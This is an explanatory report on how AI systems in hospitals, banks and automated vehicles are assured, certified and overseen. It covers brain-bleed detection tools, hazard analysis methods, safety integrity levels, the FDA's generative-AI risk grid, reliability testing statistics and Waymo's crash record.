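# Assurance and certification of AI used in hospitals, banks and transport under human oversight

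## What can be approved: the product, the organisation, the person and the use

Hospitals, banks and transport companies now use software trained on data for decisions that can hurt people. It may choose which scan a doctor reads first, hold back a payment, or steer a bus. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In most of these settings a person watches the system and can overrule it, so the evidence has to cover what that person does as well as what the system does.

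iScreen, a tool at Singapore General Hospital, is a fairly ordinary example. It analyses CT scans of the brain for bleeding within a few minutes, and Yap (2026), in *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*, reported better detection and treatment and shorter reporting times. Bleeding inside the skull is life-threatening and a CT scan can reveal it quickly, so the wait for somebody to look at the picture matters a good deal.

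Suppose a patient could insist on any check she liked before an AI tool analysed her scan. She would ask whether the tool finds bleeds. She would also ask whether the company behind it would notice and fix a fault, who in the hospital looks after it overnight, whether the doctor on duty knows what it tends to miss, and whether anybody decided that it should inform decisions in cases like hers. Different people hold the answers, and a good answer to one question gives little assurance about the others.

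### Four approvals for one tool

Whether the tool finds bleeds is a question about the product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers this question before the tool is sold. In its letter on a brain-bleed tool from mlHealth 360, the FDA (2025) identified the product as Scaida BrainCT-ICH, version 1.0. In a later letter, the FDA found another scan-sorting product, Annalise Enterprise, "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market, for the stated indications for use. An approval like this covers one product doing one job and does not cover the hospital that will use it.

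The patient's worry about faults concerns two organisations. The company has to collect complaints, trace faults to their causes and release fixes that break nothing else. The hospital has to feed the tool the right images, arrange cover at night and know who to call. People who assess AI systems often overlook these duties. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 research projects and found only one, on an ambulance service, that had applied a method for understanding the wider work around the technology, including the staff, their tasks, the organisation and the surroundings. The reviewers want more studies of that kind and were looking for this gap, but all 22 projects belonged to a programme on safety assurance, and most of them concentrated on the machine.

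Approving the person means checking that a particular operator, such as the doctor on duty, can work with a particular system. RAPID ICH, another bleed-flagging tool, has an intended use that mentions "trained radiologists", according to the record at Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device data. But a radiologist's training need not cover which bleeds this tool misses, or what to do when the flag and the image disagree. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warned aviation authorities that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and either habit can lead to poor results even with a good product.

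A use differs from a product, an organisation or a person in that somebody has to permit it, which is a different act from finding that a thing meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, includes products, persons, organisations, designs and claims among its examples of what an examiner can check, but not uses. The draft of a companion ISO/IEC standard likewise has separate annexes for schemes that certify products, management systems and persons.

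Approved uses can be narrow. According to another record at Innolitics, one brain-bleed tool is for adults only. It is meant to help staff decide which patient to assess first, not to rule out a bleed. A hospital that sent patients home because the tool had not flagged a bleed would be using an approved product for an unapproved purpose.

Local conditions also matter. At a Danish hospital, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, ran RAPID ICH on three months of emergency patients' scans from one scanner and compared it with a first-year radiology resident. A check like this shows a hospital how the product performs on its own patients, which the seller's figures cannot. Even a tool that performs well on scans may not help the department. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance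 or turnaround times* describes a study of a commercial tool on nearly 10,000 scans from 2021. Radiologists were less accurate with the tool and took longer to report scans with bleeds. The study covered one hospital and a product that is now several years old. Current tools may well do better, but a hospital would be unwise to assume so.

### The vocabulary, on the same case

Several words in this field have narrow meanings, and people misunderstand each other when they use them loosely. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A bleed that the tool fails to flag is a hazard. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

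*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that such algorithms detect 94.5 per cent of bleeds, so they miss about one in eighteen. The risk from those misses depends on how a hospital uses the algorithm. A missing flag delays diagnosis by some minutes if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, but a patient could die if unflagged scans wait until morning.

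The same ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It advises against using the word "safe" where it adds nothing, since readers tend to take it as a promise of no risk. This is why the definition of assurance includes the word "acceptably".

Verification is confirmation, by objective evidence, that the tool meets a stated requirement, such as returning a result within a minute. A tool can pass verification even if the requirement was wrong. Standards writers therefore use a separate term, validation, for evidence about a specific intended use, meaning the stated task, users, setting and limits.

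Certification is a formal statement by an examiner that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the examiner must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using what it certifies. A company's statement about its own product is called a declaration. Neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee. Authorisation is permission from a regulator or an accountable organisation to use a system for a particular purpose in a particular place. For a brain-bleed tool, the hospital's own management may well grant this permission.

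The provider is the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. An operator is a person who works with the system while it runs, here the radiologist reading the flagged scans. An overseer is responsible for monitoring the system and intervening when it goes wrong. On a quiet night one radiologist may be both operator and overseer, while a large hospital might make a senior colleague the overseer and leave the reading to others. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "operator" differently, for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. Calling a firm that runs the system an "operating company" avoids the confusion.

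### Why banks belong beside hospitals and transport

A bank's software seldom injures anyone directly, so a safety engineer may wonder why it is grouped with software for hospitals and transport. The ISO/IEC guide counts damage to property as harm, alongside injury. But its drafters probably had physical damage in mind more than financial loss, so the definition alone does not justify including banks.

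The consequences of failure differ between banks and hospitals. A model that approves payments can let a very large fraud through before anyone reviews it. A model that is too strict can freeze a wage payment or refuse a loan, and a family is harmed if it cannot reach its money on the day the rent is due. Failures also spread between banks, which may have bought the same model from the same provider. Hospitals can share a faulty tool too, but banks also owe each other money every day, so one bank's losses can leave another short of cash.

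The four approvals carry over from the hospital to the bank and the road with little strain:

| What someone approves | Hospital | Bank | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One version of the bleed-flagging software | One version of a model that holds suspicious payments | One version of the driving software |
| Organisation | The software company; the hospital | The model's provider; the bank | The manufacturer; the fleet company |
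| Person | The radiologist who reads the flagged scans | The analyst who releases or blocks held payments | The safety driver or remote supervisor |
| Use | Ordering the queue of adult emergency scans | Holding card payments for review, up to a set sum | Passenger trips in one district, in stated weather |

### What learning from data changes

Engineers who assure conventional software start by writing down what the system must do. They split that into smaller requirements, write code to meet each one and test the code against the requirement it came from. An examiner can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there.

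It may not be possible to describe learned behaviour fully in this way, as EASA told the aviation authorities. A typical tool for detecting brain bleeds has no written rule for what blood looks like on a scan. Developers gave the model labelled scans, and training adjusted its internal numbers until its answers matched the labels well enough. The examiner therefore has no such rule to check, but can go through the scans and labels and ask who chose them, who did the labelling and which kinds of patient are missing. EASA considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

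Failures of a learned model are also harder to list in advance. A pump can leak, seize or run dry, and an engineer who knows pumps can write down most of the consequences. A learned model may fail on inputs that differ from its training data in ways no one anticipated. Preston and colleagues cite a comparison in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did when the images resembled its training data. Its performance fell significantly on images from elsewhere, although nothing in the software had broken. A test samples only some of such a system's behaviour, and how well the result predicts later performance depends on how closely the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use.

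The provider can also change the model after approval. It can retrain the software and send out a new version over the network, and the hospital may see nothing different on the screen. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University Hospital of Würzburg, compared the current version of a bleed-detecting algorithm with its initial version in a set of 2,960 scans. An update calls for this sort of comparison, because good results for the old version do not automatically carry over to the new one.

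Changes to an approved system are usually managed through change control, a plan that sets out in advance which changes the provider may make and which need new evidence or approval. Not every product has such a plan. The FDA record for Siemens' syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage is marked "No" for one, so the company must seek a new decision for any significant change.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and argues that certifying a system once, before deployment, works poorly if the system later changes. It proposes tying each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence holds, so that people can see which claims are no longer supported when the model or the setting changes. Most of this is still a research agenda, though a hospital can already record which version of a model its evidence came from.

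The older methods are still useful. The code that fetches a scan and raises the alert is conventional software, and engineers can verify it in the usual way. Experience with assuring people's work may also transfer. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares principles for assuring human organisations, software and AI, and concludes that some of the human ones map onto AI more directly than onto software. This conclusion rests on a comparison of frameworks and a workshop with practitioners, so it is a suggestion more than a result. It is plausible, though, because hospitals have never had a full written specification of a doctor and rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, limits on what a junior may do alone, and review of the cases that went badly.

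### Older regimes, and the order of the work

Three other fields have long experience with parts of the problem. Armed forces use a chain of command to settle who may order the use of a system and who may stop it. Civil aviation authorities separately approve the aircraft design, the manufacturer, the pilot and the airline's operation. EASA (2026) has published draft guidance for operations in which the human may be remote or absent. Nuclear regulators license a plant based on a written safety argument, and in many countries they also license the control-room staff.

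For civilian AI, the steps follow a fairly fixed order because each depends on the one before. The provider and the deployer first describe the use, since the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. They then gather reliability evidence and use it to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use. The overseer's job needs its own design and testing; as EASA puts it, simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The deployer then qualifies its operators and gives the overseer real authority to stop the system, because a hospital or a bank has no military chain of command to provide that authority.

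Formal certification by an examiner and authorisation by whoever is responsible for the use make little sense before that. The rules for both differ between hospitals, banks and transport. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in service, and the deployer has to be ready to withdraw it at any time, including right after the provider releases an update.

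## Describing the use and setting the level of assurance it needs

The provider describes the product's use, and the deployer writes a more specific description for its own site. A team then lists the hazards, rates each one and sets a target for those that could seriously hurt someone.

### Writing the use down

Suppose a hospital wants to use software overnight that flags possible brain bleeds. The description "Helps radiologists detect brain bleeds" is accurate but too vague to be much help in identifying hazards. A more useful description might read: "Between 8 pm and 8 am, version 2.1 of the software analyses head CT scans of adults from the emergency department's scanner. It moves flagged scans to the top of the duty radiologist's list, and the radiologist reads from the top. Unflagged scans may wait for the morning shift. If the software returns no result within ten minutes, the scan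 keeps its place in the list."

The sentence about the morning shift describes most of the danger, but a provider could easily leave it out because it concerns staffing rather than software.

The description of an automated vehicle's use consists mainly of its operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. For a shuttle bus, these might be four named streets, a top speed of 30 km/h, daylight and no snow. The team also has to write down what happens when conditions move outside these limits, for instance when snow starts halfway through a trip with passengers on board. A bank would state which payments its model may hold, up to what sum, and how long a hold can last before an analyst has to decide.

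The team then rates each hazard by its severity and by whether a person would have the time and information to step in. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers similarly rate severity, how often the situation arises, and "controllability", meaning how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm.

On the hospital's list, a false flag is easy to control. The radiologist opens the scan, sees no blood and moves on, having lost a few minutes. A missed bleed is much worse, because the scan looks the same on the list as a healthy one and the patient may wait until morning.

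### Finding hazards part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of two common methods for finding hazards. The team lists the parts of the system and writes down the ways each could fail. It traces every failure to its effect on the patient, then scores severity, frequency and difficulty of noticing from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough order of priority. The team fixes what it can, starting near the top, and scores again. For the overnight tool, part of the sheet might look like this, with invented scores:

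| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gives no flag for a small bleed | The scan waits until morning | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 |
| Image transfer | Leaves out the lowest slices | The model never receives the part of the scan with the bleed | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Alert service | Stops running | No scan gets a flag | 7 | 3 | 3 | 63 |

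FMEA is useful for finding failures like the one in the image transfer row. A team thinking only about the model's accuracy would probably miss it, but a simple count of slices would catch it.

The products are less reliable than the rows, because the scores are ranks and multiplying ranks can give misleading results. For example, a fatal failure scored 10, 2 and 2 has a product of 40, while a nuisance scored 4, 5 and 3 has a product of 60. Sensible teams review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product.

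### Finding hazards when nothing has failed

FMEA starts from failures, so a team using it can overlook harm that arises while every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. STPA treats an accident as a control problem and has four steps.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a death or brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. The hazard is that a patient with an urgent condition waits too long for someone to read the scan.
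2. It draws who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The tool orders the list, the radiologist reads it and phones the emergency doctor, and the doctor treats the patient. A manager sets the rules for the night and sees average reporting times once a month.
3. It takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. Harm could follow if the action is missing, if it happens at all, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
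4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about.

If the tool doesn't take the action "move this scan to the top" for a patient with a bleed, it causes a delay, which the FMEA sheet already covers. But taking the action can also be unsafe, because every scan that moves up pushes others down. Suppose flagged scans keep arriving on a busy night. A man with a blocked artery in his brain has no bleed, so the tool correctly doesn't flag his scan, and it keeps moving down the queue until the morning shift finds it. Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, so by then he has lost his chance of that treatment.

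The model was right about every scan and the radiologist followed the rules. No row of the FMEA sheet covers this man's case, because nothing failed. The manager would not have noticed it either, since a good monthly average can hide one very long wait. A cap on waiting time would protect him, as would a phone number the emergency doctor can call to get a scan read at once.

STPA also has weaknesses. It gives no probabilities, it often produces a very long list, and the team will miss whatever they left out of the drawing. Using both methods on the same description seems worth the effort for anything that could kill someone.

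In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) explain why older methods struggle with AI. FMEA and fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, come from work on physical components that break. They have known limits for software and human behaviour, and machine learning may make those limits matter more. Stroeve and colleagues also point out that safety depends on the people, procedures and other systems around an AI system as well as on the system itself. They propose a seven-step cycle built around critical scenarios, which comes from aviation and excludes generative AI and systems that keep adapting.

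### From severity to a number

Aviation regulators turn severity into a number directly. For large aircraft, engineers sort each failure condition into a category, and the category fixes how often it may occur on average:

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
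| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. They also ruled that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

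IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises. Engineers set the level from the ratio between how often the danger would arise without the function and how often the accident would be tolerable. If pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and an explosion is tolerable once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail to close at most once in every 500 times it is needed, so the function must meet SIL 2.

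| Level | Rarely needed function: chance of failing when needed | Continuous function: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

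A hospital can borrow the arithmetic. Suppose its scanner finds 600 bleeds a year and the tool misses 5.5 per cent of them, the average in the meta-analysis of 51 studies. That makes 33 missed bleeds. If a third of them arrive at night and one delay in ten does serious harm, about one patient a year is badly hurt. Suppose the hospital's management would accept one in ten years. Then either the tool may miss only about one bleed in 200, or the hospital must stop leaving unflagged scans until morning. Changing the staffing is probably easier than finding such a tool. (A system's high-risk class under the EU AI Act settles which legal duties apply, but gives no target of this kind.)

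### Why a learned component resists the number

No competent assessor would award SIL 1 on the basis of the 5.5 per cent figure, even though it falls within the SIL 1 band if treated as the chance of failing when needed. The reasons apply to learned components in general.

The failure rates in these schemes describe hardware best, because engineers can measure how quickly a part such as a valve wears out by testing thousands of similar ones. Conventional software does not wear out, so neither field relies on a measured failure rate for it. Instead, the level determines how strict the development process must be. Much of that process is tracing code to written requirements, which is hard to apply to learned behaviour because few written requirements describe it.

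A model's error rate also changes with the patients whose scans it reads. For instance, it may rise when the hospital opens a falls clinic and more old people arrive with thin, faint bleeds.

Backup also works less well with AI models. Two independent valves that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together about once in 10,000. But two models trained on similar scans are likely to miss some of the same bleeds, so multiplying their error rates gives a joint error rate that is far too low.

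Stroeve and colleagues write that traditional hazard assessment leads to requirements and assurance levels but gives no detailed way to check whether a specific operation is safe enough. A practical answer is to set a target for the whole arrangement and assign the most demanding share of it to the simple parts. For example, a timer that puts any unread scan in front of the radiologist after an hour takes a few lines of conventional code, which engineers know how to assure. The model can then meet a less demanding target, though showing that it does still takes a lot of testing.

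### The FDA's grid

In August 2026 the FDA published a different way to rate a use in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers generative AI, software that composes text or other content in reply to open-ended requests. It is a discussion paper, and the FDA stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Besides the grid, the paper raises the idea of assessing such devices somewhat as doctors are assessed.

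The grid has two axes, and risk rises along both. The first is how independently the function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: non-directive, action directing, action taking with a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of the FDA's examples, though the firm sells help with FDA submissions and has lobbied for parts of the FDA's paper. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and telling a patient how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin both rank high, although the software only supplies information in each case.

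The FDA places a function that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat lower on the consequence axis than one that starts a set of stroke orders, including a clot-dissolving drug, though both act with no human involved. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does limited harm, allergies aside, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke is caused by bleeding.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, under which manufacturers weigh the probability of harm against its severity. The grid uses independence as a proxy for probability, since less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to reach the patient. The proxy is loose, because an adviser that is wrong half the time may hurt more people than an autonomous function that errs once in 10,000 cases. The grid makes more sense as a way to decide how much evidence to ask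 for before anyone knows the error rate.

The level of assurance needed also depends on who receives the output. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output, and it raises a similar question about generalists doing a specialist's work. The agency also considers errors in both directions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that sending too many people for care can lead to unnecessary treatment and anxiety, while sending too few delays care that people need.

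### What the critics said

The agency received more than 500 comments, and their advice conflicted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of AI models, supports having two axes but objects to much of the detail. Its main complaint is that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device. The FDA has said that some labels do not make an output less directive, but it has not said what does. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples. That seems reasonable, because two honest teams could easily place the overnight bleed tool differently, depending on whether they give more weight to the fact that it only sorts a list or to the fact that it does so without asking anyone.

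The Chamber also worries about abrupt thresholds, where a small difference in description brings a much larger burden and companies design their products to avoid the threshold rather than to address the risk. Any scheme with levels, including SIL, has this problem. The Chamber also does not want the FDA to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It argues that a tool that collects questions for a future appointment is quite unlike one that recommends changing a medicine now. This distinction is fair, but it applies only if the patient waits for the appointment.

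Lawyers found other gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III for medical devices. Lenz notes that acceptance criteria should come from a statement of what the device must do, and that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks that question arguably comes before any discussion of risk.

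Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for the product itself, but the maker of the bleed tool does not know that unflagged scans wait until morning unless the hospital tells it.

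### How a rating comes out too low

A low rating saves money, and the simplest way to get one is to describe the use too narrowly. For example, a provider might write that its tool only sorts the queue, even though everyone involved expects tired staff to treat an unflagged scan as clear. A narrow use is fine when something enforces it. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the software enforces the limit. A limit that exists only in the manual is much weaker. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their intended-use statements. Asking night staff how they would use the tool is an easy way to start.

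A label such as "advice only" can have the same effect. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and an output can become more directive by being specific or personal, even if it avoids the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. Conversations need particular care because a chat that opens with general facts about insulin can end with a suggested dose ten messages later, which a team would miss if it rated only the opening message.

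A human reviewer justifies a lower level of assurance only if that person has the time and information to disagree with the system, which makes adding one the most tempting shortcut. On the FDA's grid, a supervising clinician moves a function down from fully autonomous, and the Chamber wants the consequence axis to account for any human reviewer and their qualifications. But even a qualified analyst who must clear 300 held payments an hour has only twelve seconds for each. If the screen shows only a score and two buttons, the analyst has no basis for disagreeing, and the bank is in effect running an autonomous system.

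Chemical engineers give human oversight less credit. They commonly assume that even a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time will respond wrongly about one time in ten, so adding that operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. An AI system's overseer often has no alarm, because the system does not detect its own mistakes. Until someone has measured the catch rate, meaning the share of errors the overseer notices and corrects, it is prudent to rate the function as if it had no overseer.

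## Gathering reliability evidence: how much testing is enough

Once a team has set a target, it has to show that the system meets it. How much testing this takes depends mostly on how rare the failure must be. A hospital can check a target of one missed bleed in 200 in about a year, but nobody can test aircraft software for long enough to check the target for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours.

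### The rule of three

Suppose a tool misses a fraction p of all bleeds. Its chance of getting through n bleeds without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, such a clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

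(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If the AI misses none of 300 bleeds, the upper bound on its miss rate is one in 100. A hospital that wants to leave unflagged scans until morning, and can therefore accept only one miss in 200, needs the AI to catch 600 bleeds in a row. Collecting that many cases takes a year if the hospital scans 600 bleeds a year.

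Even a good tool can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 bleed in 1,000, five times better than the target, still has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 600. The hospital can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two misses. About 950 bleeds with at most one miss, or 1,260 with at most two, would support the same claim. The hospital has to choose the plan before it starts, because a team that extends the test whenever the tool misses a bleed will pass bad tools more than 5 per cent of the time.

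### What the rule assumes

The trials have to be independent. A patient with a bleed may have several scans in a week, and a tool that misses the bleed on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too, so testers should count each patient, rather than each scan, as one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption and adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

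The test cases also have to resemble those in real use and occur in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. Nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another, and this is still mostly true for learned models.

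The system must stay the same throughout. If the provider retrains the model after 400 clean bleeds, the count goes back to zero.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital will record a success. Finding such cases requires a second reader, or a search of the records for patients who returned in worse condition. This often costs more than running the tool.

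### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

By the rule of three, showing a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one unit running day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand units about 342 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, looked for ways around this. They first considered reliability growth models, which use the history of bugs found and fixed to predict how reliable a program has become. They fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment. Over the first six bugs, the program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But they extrapolated that programmers would have to remove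 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Those left cause failures only rarely, so fixing each one helps less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program.

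They also found that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about a 50:50 chance of getting through another 1,000. For the observer to give it an even chance of running a million hours without failure after the same test, they essentially have to believe before the test begins that it will run that long.

The developer's track record provides only limited evidence. If a company has finished ten projects and all ten met their target, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That is good enough for many purposes, but far below the confidence that aviation needs.

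Such software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers could establish this only after many switches had been in use for a long time.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for hospitals. If software receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly, many years of use fit into a short test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second to test each, the expected wait for a failure in their example falls from over a million years to about sixteen months. A bleed tool is somewhat similar because it can work through thousands of stored scans overnight, though testers can use only those scans for which somebody knows the right answer.

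### How many miles without a death

Road deaths are frequent, but showing through test driving that automated vehicles cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers could still take years. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the vehicles would have to drive without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

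Stronger claims need much more driving:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The measured rate is within 20 per cent of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is better than the human one, if the true improvement is 20 per cent | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

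The last row also assumes that the company wants an 80 per cent chance of proving the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling their vehicles. But a large fleet can reach the figures in the injury column, and one company has now passed them all.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board:

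| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, and cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing the number of human crashes with the number of crashed Waymo cars would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo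 Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when Waymo's total was 56.7 million miles.

Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, which is right for a city that wants to know whether the taxis reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with such drivers, but Waymo says that nobody publishes the mileage data for it. The effect of the cars' age is easier to check. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous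 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for people in recent models with modern safety features.

Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge, crash by crash, what a reasonable person would report. They kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes from several companies, and other researchers might keep more or fewer.

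IIHS is more critical of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that files reports but does not show how often the vehicles crash. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand, so the results do not carry over to a snowy country road.

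### What the figures can and cannot show about deaths

At the rate it was driving, Waymo must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026. This is limited evidence of safety because those miles have to be free of deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeways and rural roads, where people drive faster. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately.

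In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's claim that it was already saving lives, because nobody yet knew whether that would prove true. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that at that pace it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. The fleet has since grown far faster than his estimate assumed, so the 20-year figure no longer applies.

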